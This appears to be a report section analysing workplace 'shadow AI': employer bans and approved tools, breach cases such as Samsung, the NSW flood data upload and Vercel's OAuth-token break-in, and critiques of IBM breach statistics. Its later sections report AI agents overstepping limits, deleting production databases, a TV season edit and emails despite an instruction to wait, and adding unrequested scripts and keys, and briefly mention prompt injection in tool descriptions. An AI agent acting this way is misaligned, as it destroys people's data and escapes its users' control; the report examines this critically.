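Employers mostly choose among bans, approved tools, disclosure rules and notices that inform staff without blocking anything. The planner's choice helps predict some effects of each. The table separates bans that exist only as written policy from bans enforced by blocking websites, because they work differently.

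| Response | What changes for the worker | Expected effect on unapproved use | Expected effect on what the employer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on paper | Telling means admitting a breach | Small, unless discovery is likely | Less |
| Ban with blocking | Other tools take more effort to reach | Lower, especially on company devices | Less, for use that moves to phones |
| Approved tool | She can get most of the benefit openly | Lower, if the tool is good enough | More, for use that moves to the tool |
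| Disclosure rule | Silence becomes a breach | Lower, but with more hiding | More or less, depending on the penalty for honesty |
| Notice without blocking | She learns the rule and that someone may be watching | Lower among those who didn't know the rule | About the same |

### The evidence on bans

The most quotable evidence against bans comes from Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*. They built a model of five levels of governance and concluded that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. The model counts how many of seven kinds of technical control an employer uses, such as DLP software and gateways that block websites. One of its main outputs is the share of the protection in existing AI risk frameworks that the employer can't enforce against personal accounts:

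gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × number of controls ÷ 7)

Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a ban with no technical controls, so in their model it leaves the gap at 0.77. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08. The finding about prohibition follows from this definition and would be the same whatever real employees did. The 0.77 also depends on the assumption that only a quarter of the frameworks' protection is enforceable when employees own the accounts. Bello and Hastings are open about this and call the model "directional", but Canale and Soulis cite it to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

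An employer that blocks AI websites has at least one control. In the formula, this reduces the gap only to 0.67, because every control has the same weight. The model therefore can't show whether blocking works.

The one Australian operator that reported no shadow use had blocked unapproved AI tools early and comprehensively, which is some evidence that blocking can work. Its staff had reasons to want better tools, since some of its databases dated from the 1980s. Acting early may have helped, because people had not yet built their routines around a chatbot.

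This is one manager's account of what the organisation had noticed. Staff could have been using AI on their phones, as interviewees elsewhere feared they would under a ban. One of those interviewees objected that on personal devices "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations".

But a ban can be worthwhile even if it moves some use out of sight. Suppose 300 employees paste documents into chatbots on their work laptops. A block stops 240 of them, and the other 60 switch to their phones, where the employer can't see what they do. Since only a fifth of the users remain, the block does more harm than good only if each of them causes more than five times as much harm as before. That could happen if security staff had been catching the worst uploads in time, but it seems unlikely if nobody was reading the alerts. Phones also make bulk uploads harder, since photographing a 200-page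 report takes much longer than attaching it.

The Melbourne survey found a higher rate of misuse at employers with a ban, but this doesn't establish what effect bans have, because some of those employers may have introduced the ban in response to misuse.

### Whether approved tools replace personal accounts

According to Axios, companies had moved from blanket bans to paid business products by May 2025, but the stigma remained. Axios said the bans were "gone", which overstated the change, since some of the Australian operators interviewed months later still blocked unapproved tools. Several operators preferred to offer a substitute first, and some restricted public tools only once it was in place. One interviewee expected staff without one to find their own.

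Interviewees generally thought approved tools reduced the risk but didn't fully replace personal accounts, particularly where staff found the approved tool limited or hard to get. Staff may keep using personal accounts partly because they don't know what the approved tools already include. At one operator, staff who asked for ChatGPT or Claude were told they could switch on some of those models inside Copilot.

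These are managers' impressions, and no public data seem to track the same employees before and after they get an approved tool. The closest are Verizon's logs, in which the share of AI users with non-corporate accounts fell slightly over a year, although the number of such users probably rose. But the logs combine companies that had an approved tool with companies that didn't, so they can't show what difference the tool made.

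An employer could test whether approved tools reduce personal-account use by giving licences to half of its departments three months before the others. If personal-account use fell in those departments and not in the others, the licences would be the likely reason. The employer would need to count people as well as accounts, because an employee who adds a company account but uses her personal one as much as before still lowers the personal share of accounts.

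Some employers may prefer not to know how their staff use AI. Yang and colleagues cite a January 2024 ruling by Hamburg's labour court on employees who used ChatGPT with permission through personal accounts. The court held that the employer wasn't monitoring them as long as it didn't know who used ChatGPT, when, how or how much. That reasoning might not cover a company account with logs the employer can read.

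### Disclosure rules and notices

Disclosure does help managers. In the consulting experiment, when managers had to guess which briefs involved ChatGPT, the more they worried about leaks and false information, the less willing they were to authorise it. Among managers who were told, worry made almost no difference. A manager who knows which pages came from ChatGPT can check them. But the managers who were told also gave the analysts less credit for effort, so the disclosure rule helped managers at the analysts' expense.

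An employer might avoid some of this by having staff register their tools with a security team that doesn't pass the names on to anyone who decides on pay or promotion. Workers in Almog's study relied on AI more, and were more accurate, when the person rating them couldn't see their AI use. This arrangement wouldn't suit work in which the manager has to check AI output, such as legal citations, but it would suit a planner who summarises public documents.

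Notices are less demanding for workers. Some Australian operators showed a warning against sharing sensitive data, or used software that nudged staff towards compliant behaviour. Canale and Soulis propose a notice that appears when their software finds an AI agent on a computer. The user has to acknowledge the notice but can carry on working.

A notice should help most with workers who don't know the rule, and the Melbourne survey suggests there are many of them. It gives little reason to stop to workers who know the rule and have decided the time saved is worth the risk. If it appears every morning, people will probably dismiss it without reading it. Careful users may also learn from it which computer to avoid.

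Neither Canale and Soulis nor the Australian interviewees reported how a notice changed what people did. An employer could easily test this by showing the notice on a random half of its laptops and comparing uploads to personal accounts over the following month. It would need to run an anonymous survey too, because a fall in uploads could also mean that people had switched to their phones.

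## Leaks and break-ins traced to employees' AI tools

Journalists say an employee has "leaked" a file to ChatGPT even if she only uploaded it. They use the same word when a provider trains a model on the file, when strangers can read it online, and when a thief steals it from an intermediary company. An upload doesn't necessarily lead to any of the other three, and most of these events do no harm unless something else also goes wrong.

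| Event | What has happened | What harm still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches a provider | An outside company holds a copy | Nothing more, if the transfer itself breaks a law or contract. Otherwise, someone who misuses or steals the copy |
| A provider trains on it | The text has slightly changed a model | A model that repeats the text to someone who can use it |
| It becomes public | Strangers can open it | Someone who finds it and misuses it |
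| A thief takes it through an intermediary | An attacker has broken into a tool that the employee connected to her work | Access that leads to something valuable and lasts long enough to use |

The uploads that Verizon's contributors recorded were on their way to AI tools, and the counts don't show what happened to the text afterwards.

Several things have to happen before a single paste causes harm through training, which is probably the risk that worries people most. The provider has to choose the conversation for training, and its filters have to fail to remove the confidential part. The model then has to memorise that part, which is more likely for text that appears many times in the training data than for text that appears once. Finally, somebody has to write a prompt that makes the model reproduce the text, and realise that it is genuine.

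Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data by probing a model, a technique called model inversion. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of those that reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, 24% reported model inversion. But these were AI systems that the organisations had deployed, some of them trained in-house, so the figure is poor evidence of whether attackers could recover a single file from a public chatbot's training data.

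Theft through an intermediary differs from the other events because the employee needn't have pasted anything. If she has let a tool read her mailbox, a thief who steals that access can read messages she never thought of showing to an AI.

### Samsung and the New South Wales flood programme

The best-known case dates from spring 2023. Soon after Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, Korean media reported that employees had entered source code and the contents of a meeting. Samsung limited the length of prompts, and in May it banned generative AI on company devices because it worried that it could not retrieve or delete what staff had sent to outside servers. No public evidence has emerged that the code reached a competitor.

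The Samsung division had approved ChatGPT, as CISA later did for its acting director, although people often cite the case as shadow AI. Approval alone therefore didn't prevent the upload. A business account with suitable terms could have kept the code out of training, though OpenAI would still have received it. The harm depended little on the model's abilities, since Samsung would also have lost control of the code if an engineer had pasted it into a free code-formatting website.

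The case in New South Wales, Australia, is more recent and better documented. After floods in 2022, the state's Reconstruction Authority ran a programme to buy back flood-prone homes, help rebuild them or make them more resilient. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary member of staff uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised, according to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the agency called this person a "former contractor".

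The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. Early reports, including iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*, put the number of people affected at up to 3,000, but forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information. It did not include bank details or passport, driving licence, tax file or health insurance card numbers.

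The agency has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party (presumably other than OpenAI, which received the file) has accessed it. It considers the risk of misuse low. Whether OpenAI could train on the spreadsheet depends on the account's terms and settings, which the agency has not described.

No one is known to have published or stolen the uploaded data, but the agency still had to notify the applicants and the state's privacy commissioner, hire forensic analysts, pay for support services and search the internet and dark web for the data. It also commissioned an independent review. People who had already lost homes or lived through a flood learned that their health details had gone to an outside software provider.

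The agency told the public in October 2025, nearly seven months after the upload. It needed some of that time to work out whose data was in the file, so the delay doesn't show how long it was unaware of the upload.

An approved tool might have prevented this breach, but only if temporary staff had access to it and the agency allowed health data in it. With a suitable contract, the provider would then have processed the spreadsheet on the agency's behalf. The agency has limited manual downloads from SmartyGrants, one of its core systems, tightened access to its systems and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. The first two measures would also help stop a temporary worker from emailing the spreadsheet home.

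Any outside website that accepted spreadsheets would have created the same exposure, so the harm didn't depend on what the model could do with the data. But the model's ability may well have prompted the upload, since someone with 12,000 rows to sort has little reason to send them to a program that can't read them. As models get better at handling long files, employees will have more reason to upload whole databases instead of pasting a paragraph.

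### How one permission led into Vercel

Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed a break-in that had begun at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool used by one of its employees. Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describe different parts of the chain, and together they give this sequence:

1. In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer product in which AI agents helped to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions.
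2. An attacker got into Context.ai's cloud systems and probably took the OAuth tokens of some consumer users. A token is the digital key that an application keeps after a user clicks "allow".
3. The attacker used a token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's email and document system, and took over the employee's account there.
4. That account gave the attacker access to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
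5. From there, the attacker moved into internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.

Someone who steals a token can do whatever the user allowed the application to do, and "Allow All" granted very broad permissions. Vercel has not published how the attacker went from having access through a token to controlling the whole account.

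Vercel stored environment variables that customers had marked "sensitive" in a form that nobody could read back, and it had no evidence that the attacker accessed their values. The "non-sensitive" variables were just those that nobody had marked. They could still contain passwords and keys, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace any that were stored there.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes, which many developers build into their own products. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. The attacker had demanded $2 million, according to The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*.

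The token was stored with Context.ai, although The Record describes the tool as installed on the Vercel employee's device, which can suggest that the break-in started there. Several security companies traced the attack to password-stealing malware that infected a device in February, allegedly one belonging to a Context.ai employee. If they are right, securing every Vercel laptop would not have prevented the break-in.

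It isn't clear whether Vercel's rules banned the tool. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, and Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant the permissions without an administrator's approval. If nobody at Vercel had assessed the tool, its use was unapproved in the broad sense. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes the incident to a gap in definitions rather than in procurement. A company that checks its suppliers may never check a tool it didn't buy, even if the tool can read the company's documents.

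The lack of a contract might also have delayed a warning. When Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March, it informed one customer it had identified as affected. A supplier contract could have required it to notify Vercel too, though it would have had little to report then. It realised only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens.

Approving Context.ai's business product could have prevented this break-in. That product ran in customers' own systems, and the company reports that the attack didn't affect it. If Vercel had approved the consumer product instead, the attacker could still have stolen the same token. A more reliable safeguard would have been a setting that required an administrator's consent before employees could connect outside applications to their work accounts, because it works even when an employee doesn't think to ask.

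The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) counts the break-in as an AI incident because the attacker got in through an AI tool. That seems a reasonable rule for a database of incidents, but it doesn't mean that the model caused the harm. The attacker used a permission the employee had granted to the tool, and the same attack would have worked through a calendar application with that permission. AI mattered earlier, when the promise of an agent that could edit files across several applications gave the employee a reason to grant so much access.

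Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, believed AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, because they moved fast and understood Vercel well. Vercel's bulletin attributes the same speed and knowledge to a "highly sophisticated" attacker. Even if Rauch is right, the attackers used their own AI. The employee's tool gave them access to Vercel's accounts but no new attack capabilities.

### What the 43% is a share of

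The most-quoted figures on how common such cases are come from IBM's annual studies. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM, which sells security products, pays for the work and analyses the results. In the 2025 study, 20% of organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI. The figure rose to 43% in the 2026 study, which covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

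Press accounts disagree about what the 43% figure is a percentage of. Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (2026) calls it a share of all security breaches, while Cybersecurity Dive calls it a share of security incidents. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says only that incidents "more than doubled to 43 percent". ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), the most detailed of these accounts, gives it as a share of the sample.

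ComplexDiscovery is almost certainly right that the 43% is a share of the 602 breached organisations, or about 259 of them. The figure continues a series from the 2025 report, which asked each organisation, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" In that report, 20% answered yes, 69% answered no and 11% were unsure. The 43% can't be a share of all security incidents, because one company may deal with hundreds of incidents in a year but gives only one answer.

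"43% of breaches" is closer to accurate, since the study looks at a breach at each organisation. But an organisation can truthfully report a shadow AI incident if an employee's chatbot caused a minor incident in May and criminals stole its customer database through an unrelated flaw in October. In 2025, IBM obscured the difference between having such an incident and being breached because of it when it wrote that shadow AI incidents "accounted for 20% of breaches".

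Two other results in the 2025 report suggest that the shadow AI incident and the breach were often separate. Customers' personal data was lost in 65% of the breaches that involved shadow AI, but only 44% of organisations with a shadow AI incident listed data compromise among its effects. Unless they answered inconsistently, some of these organisations must have lost data in a breach without blaming the loss on the shadow AI incident.

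The rise from 20% to 43% is large enough that it probably reflects some real change, but IBM recruits different organisations each year, so the rise doesn't show that any organisation got worse. Verizon's logs also show that employees' regular use of AI tripled over a similar period. As more people use AI, more incidents will involve it, even if the risk of each use stays the same.

Organisations may also have become better at noticing shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that the share regularly auditing for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%, which is some evidence against this. In 2025, the survey put that question only to organisations with an AI policy, which were 37% of the sample. So about one in eight of all the organisations surveyed ran such audits (0.37 × 0.34), and many of the others that answered no may not have looked for shadow AI.

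### Why breached organisations can't give a general rate

Every organisation in IBM's studies had suffered a breach, so the 43% does not apply to organisations in general. Suppose that 10% of all organisations have a breach in a given year, and that 43% of those also have a shadow AI incident. The overall rate of shadow AI incidents would then be 4.3% if none of the other organisations had one, and 94.3% if all the others did. IBM's data can't narrow this range because nobody interviewed organisations without a breach.

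For the same reason, the studies can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. If 43% of organisations without a breach also had a shadow AI incident, the two would be unrelated. If only 10% did, shadow AI would be associated with breaches, though weak security could still be the cause of both. Researchers would need to ask similar organisations that had not suffered a breach the same question.

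Ponemon also chose which breached organisations to approach by judgement, not at random, and believes its choice favoured those with more mature privacy or security programmes. It did not test whether organisations that declined differed from those that took part. IBM therefore warns that margins of error can't be applied to the results.

The 2025 study also covered only breaches with between 2,960 and 113,620 compromised records. The New South Wales breach would have been too small to qualify if each person affected is counted as one record. If many shadow AI incidents involve a single spreadsheet, the study may miss a large share of them, and its average costs are for breaches more serious than a typical upload.

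### Where the $670,000 comes from

In the 2025 report, breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with low levels or none, a difference of the widely quoted $670,000. But breaches that actually involved a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million on average, only about $200,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

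The two figures compare different groups. For the $4.74 million and the $4.07 million to average out at $4.44 million, roughly half the organisations must have had high levels of shadow AI, but only a fifth reported an incident. The $670,000 therefore mostly reflects breaches at organisations where staff used a lot of unapproved AI, whether or not it played any part in the breach. IBM's summary obscures this by attributing the $670,000 to "those breaches", meaning the ones due to shadow AI incidents.

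The $200,000 comparison is also slightly awkward because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches. Removing them gives the average cost of the other breaches. The same calculation works for 2026, using the overall average of $4.99 million and the $5.39 million that ComplexDiscovery reports for breaches involving shadow AI.

| Study | Organisations with a shadow AI incident | Their average cost | Average cost for the others | Difference |
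|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | $4.63 million | about $4.39 million | about $0.24 million |
| 2026 | 43% | $5.39 million | about $4.69 million | about $0.70 million |

The difference nearly tripled in a year. It is now close to the old figure of $670,000, but only by coincidence, because the old figure compared levels of use.

These differences don't show that shadow AI made breaches more expensive. Organisations with a lot of unapproved AI may also be larger, spread their data over more systems or have weaker security, any of which could raise the cost. IBM estimated the effect of each of 30 factors in isolation, without holding the other 29 constant. The estimated effect was about $200,000 for shadow AI and about $208,000 for security system complexity, and an organisation with too many systems to keep track of could easily have both.

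Country alone could account for most of the $670,000 difference. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample, and their breaches cost $10.22 million on average, so the rest must have averaged about $3.7 million. IBM hasn't published how the American organisations were split between those with high levels of shadow AI and the others, but a fairly small imbalance would be enough. If they made up 16% of the first group and 6% of the second, the first group's average would be about $650,000 higher even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach.

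The high cost of a breach could also be the reason shadow AI is found. An expensive breach brings in outside investigators, who may spend months going through logs and find personal chatbot accounts. After a cheap breach, nobody looks, so the organisation reports little or no shadow AI.

Shadow AI may cause some of the extra cost. In 2025, breaches involving it took 247 days to find and contain, about six days longer than average, and IBM thinks this probably raised their cost. They were also more likely to expose customers' personal data, which is expensive to deal with. An investigator who doesn't know which accounts staff used would plausibly take longer to find out what they uploaded. A better estimate would come from comparing organisations of similar size, country and security budget, and establishing whether each breach began with shadow AI.

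### Incidents with approved AI

IBM's studies contain no individual cases, so they can't show which breaches an approved tool would have prevented. Approved tools also have security incidents. In 2025, 13% of the organisations reported one that led to a breach, and the comparable share for 2026 was 21%. Both shares are lower than those for shadow AI, but IBM didn't measure how much staff used each kind of tool, so the difference doesn't show that approved tools are safer. A tool that few people use will cause few incidents even if it is badly run.

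The causes resemble that of the Vercel break-in. In 2025, the most common type of incident on AI models and applications involved their suppliers, including compromised applications and plug-ins. In 2026, compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of causes, as did badly configured cloud systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) traces many of these breaches to weaknesses in the organisation's wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Attacks that exploit how a model works were the most expensive in 2026, with model inversion at $6.07 million and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, at $5.89 million. These are still attacks on a model, not harms that depend on how capable the model is.

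## When the employee's tool is an agent

Because an agent acts by itself, it can delete or expose data without a thief being involved and without the employee pasting anything.

Suppose the planner at the water company hands her weekly job of summarising regulatory documents to an agent on her work laptop, and lets it read her mailbox and a shared folder. The agent writes a script that collects new documents, schedules it to run each Monday, and saves an access key so that the script can log in without her. It also installs a connector to post the summary in her team's chat. She asked only for a summary, and nobody at the company has assessed any of these additions. If she moves to another department, they may all keep running.

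Canale and Soulis call such leftovers artifacts. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data that Anthropic released in 2024. Developers call such a connector an MCP server, although it is often a small program on the user's laptop. When it runs there, it "runs with your user account permissions", according to the standard's documentation.

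The planner's agent normally has her permissions too, so when it deletes a file from the shared folder, the system checks whether she is allowed to delete it, but not whether she wants to. Agents often ask for confirmation before a risky step, but users can turn this off. In an analysis by UpGuard, reported by SecurityBrief US, one in five developers let their agent delete files without restriction. Nearly 20% of the files UpGuard reviewed let an agent save changes straight to the main code repository, so no colleague had to check the changes first.

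### Tools that make other tools

Before agents, an employee who wanted an unapproved tool usually had to find one someone else had built. Canale and Soulis (November 2026) argue that agents make shadow IT grow faster because building a small tool now takes almost no effort and some of the new tools are themselves agents. An automation that calls a language model can write further scripts without anyone asking for them.

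They express this in an equation for the number of unapproved artifacts in an organisation:

artifacts next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × artifacts this month + ρ × agent users

- δ is the share of artifacts retired each month, either because the organisation finds and removes them or because people abandon them.
- φ is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
- σ is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates in a month.
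- ρ is the number of artifacts that each user of an unapproved agent creates in a month.

Suppose a company has 1,000 artifacts and 5% of them disappear each month (δ = 0.05), a loss of 50. If 200 of the artifacts are agentic (φ = 0.2) and each creates a new one every two months (σ = 0.5), they add 100 a month. The total therefore grows to 1,050 after a month even if employees create nothing. At 5% a month, it doubles in about 14 months. The paper uses δ = 0.05 and σφ = 0.10 as an illustration, but the separate values of σ and φ here are invented.

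When σφ is greater than δ, the stock of artifacts grows exponentially even if nobody else starts using agents. When σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off at ρ ÷ (δ − σφ) artifacts per agent user. Suppose the company retires 15% of its artifacts a month instead of 5%, every employee uses an unapproved agent, and each creates one artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5). The stock settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 artifacts per employee. That is still ten times the level Canale and Soulis calculate for older shadow IT, so retirement alone would not undo the effect of agents. The company could also lower ρ by limiting what users can install, or reduce the number of unapproved users by offering a good approved agent.

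Canale and Soulis assume that employees take up agents gradually, with half using one after about seven months. For simplicity, the table starts with no artifacts and assumes that every employee uses an unapproved agent from the first month, with ρ = 0.5.

| Retired each month (δ) | Reproduction (σφ) | Artifacts per employee after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 8.0 | 22 | 177 |
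| 15% | 0.10 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

The last two rows are identical because only the difference between δ and σφ affects the result. A company that removes artifacts diligently while they reproduce quickly has the same count as one that removes few while none reproduce, so a company can't estimate σ by counting artifacts. The first year's figures are also poor evidence of exponential growth, since a company whose staff created artifacts faster could reach eight per employee without any reproduction. To estimate σ, a company would have to record whether a person or another artifact had prompted each new one.

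### The missing measurement

Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, in which tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in just over a year. This shows that agents are acting more often, but not that artifacts are creating other artifacts.

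They also point out that exponential growth follows from the form of the equation. In real organisations, computing budgets, employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating would limit growth. The forecasts that make rapid growth look plausible come from analysts and vendors, and mostly concern software that employers buy deliberately.

The equation also uses one value of φ, the agentic share, for all artifacts, whether people or automations created them. But only the share among artifacts made by automations determines whether growth is exponential, because an agentic script that produces only ordinary scripts adds no new agents. In the example with 1,000 artifacts, if one in twenty of the artifacts made by automations is agentic, instead of one in five, the reproduction rate falls to 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. That is below the 5% retirement rate, so the stock levels off. This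 seems likely, since most automations do a narrow job that doesn't require building another agent.

Retirement is hard to interpret too, because δ doesn't distinguish abandoned artifacts from removed ones. If the planner stops using her Monday script, it may create no more artifacts, but the key it stored could still open her mailbox. The number of artifacts is also a poor measure of danger, since one script that can change payroll records is more dangerous than a hundred that rename photographs.

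Canale and Soulis think organisations deliberately retire almost none of these artifacts because they can't see most of them. They cite a claim that security teams see only a third of their organisation's AI. The claim comes from *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), a press release from Snyk, which sells software security tools. Snyk searched about 1.39 million code repositories and found that a list of models would show only about a third of the AI components, which also include agent frameworks and datasets. The claim assumes that security teams list only models. Snyk didn't measure what the teams knew, and the repositories it searched don't show which agents run on employees' laptops.

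The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) is more relevant. Only 21% of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed had a formal process for retiring agents. The title is misleading because the 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, so they knew about those agents by the time they answered. Another department may also have approved them. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even so, the results suggest that deliberate retirement of agents is uncommon and haphazard, but not close to zero everywhere.

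### Half of developers, and no one at the utilities

The two most informative sources on how widely agents have spread seem to contradict each other. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server on their machines. Managers at Australian infrastructure operators interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported no unapproved agents.

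Both can be true because Snyk counted installations whether or not the employer had approved them. Developers are also unusual, since software development accounts for 90% of MCP server downloads, according to the tool analysis that Canale and Soulis cite. A water company with 1,000 employees might have 20 developers. If half of them had a connector, that would be 10 people, or 1% of the staff, and none of the connectors would be unapproved if the company had supplied them.

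Snyk's sample probably also overstates use among developers in general, because it included early adopters of Snyk's product for securing AI-assisted development. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026, when personal agents were just starting to spread. Some of the operators had switched off agent features in their software.

The managers may also have missed some agents. One manager recalled that staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and that managers heard about them only when the builders wanted to share them. Managers might never hear about an agent that someone built for private use.

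Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) gives one hint about approval. It reports 4,524 different server configurations among roughly 5,000 developers who had a server. Some may differ only in a folder name, but employers are unlikely to have assessed thousands of configurations one by one. One in seven developers with a server had at least one security problem in their setup. Snyk also found 392 cases of prompt injection hidden in tool descriptions, which an agent reads to learn how to use a tool.

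Evidence about other office workers is thinner. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes one sign that agents have moved beyond software teams. Akamai warns about agents inside companies but counts only AI browser extensions, which 9.5% of users at large companies and 17.7% at medium-sized ones had installed. Nearly three quarters of these extensions requested permissions that Akamai rates as high or critical. Some extensions can act on web pages while others only summarise them, so the figures don't show how many people use an agent.

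### Databases, a television season and lecture notes

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its entire production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) attributes the loss to a coding agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment. When the agent had a problem with a login credential, it sent the company's hosting provider, Railway, a command that deleted the live data. Rental businesses lost access to reservations and payment records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup, so some recent data was permanently lost.

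This was apparently approved use. The founder publicly warned that companies were connecting agents to live systems faster than they were building safeguards, and didn't blame an employee for using a forbidden tool. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, the software that ran the agent, but Anthropic only supplied the model. The distinction matters because the other companies could help prevent a repeat without a more reliable model. Cursor could require a confirmation, Railway could delay deletions, and PocketOS could keep credentials for live systems away from an agent doing test work.

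Amazon had a similar failure in 2025 with Kiro, a coding agent that it makes, so the tool was certainly approved. While fixing a problem, the agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment. According to Halamish and Tokarev, this caused an outage of about 13 hours in a system that customers use to analyse their cloud costs.

In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both could have contributed, since a person must have given the agent access. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes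 law professor's entire syllabus*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a smaller loss that included a year of lecture notes. It isn't clear whether the employer had approved the agent in either case.

The best-documented cases are poor evidence that unapproved agents are especially dangerous. They may be easier to find because customers notice when a company's service stops, while an employee who loses her own files to a forbidden agent has reason to keep quiet. It is also hard to predict which kind of agent does more damage. An unapproved agent is less likely to have restricted credentials and tested backups, but an approved one may have access to the company's most important systems.

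Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, tried to count such incidents. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They identified 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Deletion was the largest category of actual damage, with 65 cases. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December.

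The rise may only reflect the spread of coding agents, and press interest may also have brought more reports to light. The collection also covers more than damage by employees' agents. It includes stranded robotaxis, a retailer's customer service chatbot and complaints that individual users posted online, such as one about an agent that erased much of a Windows drive while its user was away for 40 minutes. Halamish and Tokarev classified the cases by the damage done, not by whether anyone had approved the agent.

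### Personal agents with work accounts

Early in 2026, many people began using OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps. It can read and write files and run commands. By February, security experts were warning about it (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*).

Some employers reacted quickly to OpenClaw. Massive warned its staff about it on 26 January, before any of them had installed it, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Valere banned it after an employee mentioned it internally on 29 January. At Meta, an executive told a team that they could lose their jobs for installing it on their regular work laptops. These cases count against the premise that workers adopt AI before their employers have rules for it. But all three are technology companies, where managers tend to hear about new tools early, and journalists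 couldn't have reported a response from companies that hadn't noticed OpenClaw.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on making AI systems behave as intended, told an OpenClaw agent to wait for her confirmation before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails from her main inbox anyway, TechTarget reports. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. It isn't clear whether the inbox or the computer was for work, so this may not have been workplace use. Her instruction to wait was only text for the model to follow. If the agent had had permission to read emails but not to delete them, it couldn't have deleted any even if it ignored the instruction.

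However, restricting permissions one account at a time isn't always enough. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a personal agent that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up to report on his bank accounts each month. He gave it read-only access and told it to send the report to a private group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". Instead, it posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack, revealing his balance, savings and biggest expenses.

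The read-only setting had worked, since the agent didn't move any money. But Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and his agents all shared the same connections. Because he ran the company, he had in effect approved the use himself, though he evidently hadn't realised what he was allowing. He then disconnected his agents from everything.

The mistake that brought Mac's private information into work could also send work information out. An employee's agent might summarise a client's contract from her work mailbox and post the summary to a chat with her friends. Heaton writes that in most Microsoft 365 setups, an employee can connect an assistant to her work email with one click, as was apparently also possible at Vercel.

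Attackers could also exploit employees' agents, as the NCSC warned. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet, many with default settings. The scan doesn't show how many had access to an employer's systems. According to Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats*, it would be extremely hard for an employer's monitoring to detect the theft of company data through a copy that had such access and ran on an employee's own device.

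## What employers, AI providers and regulators can each see

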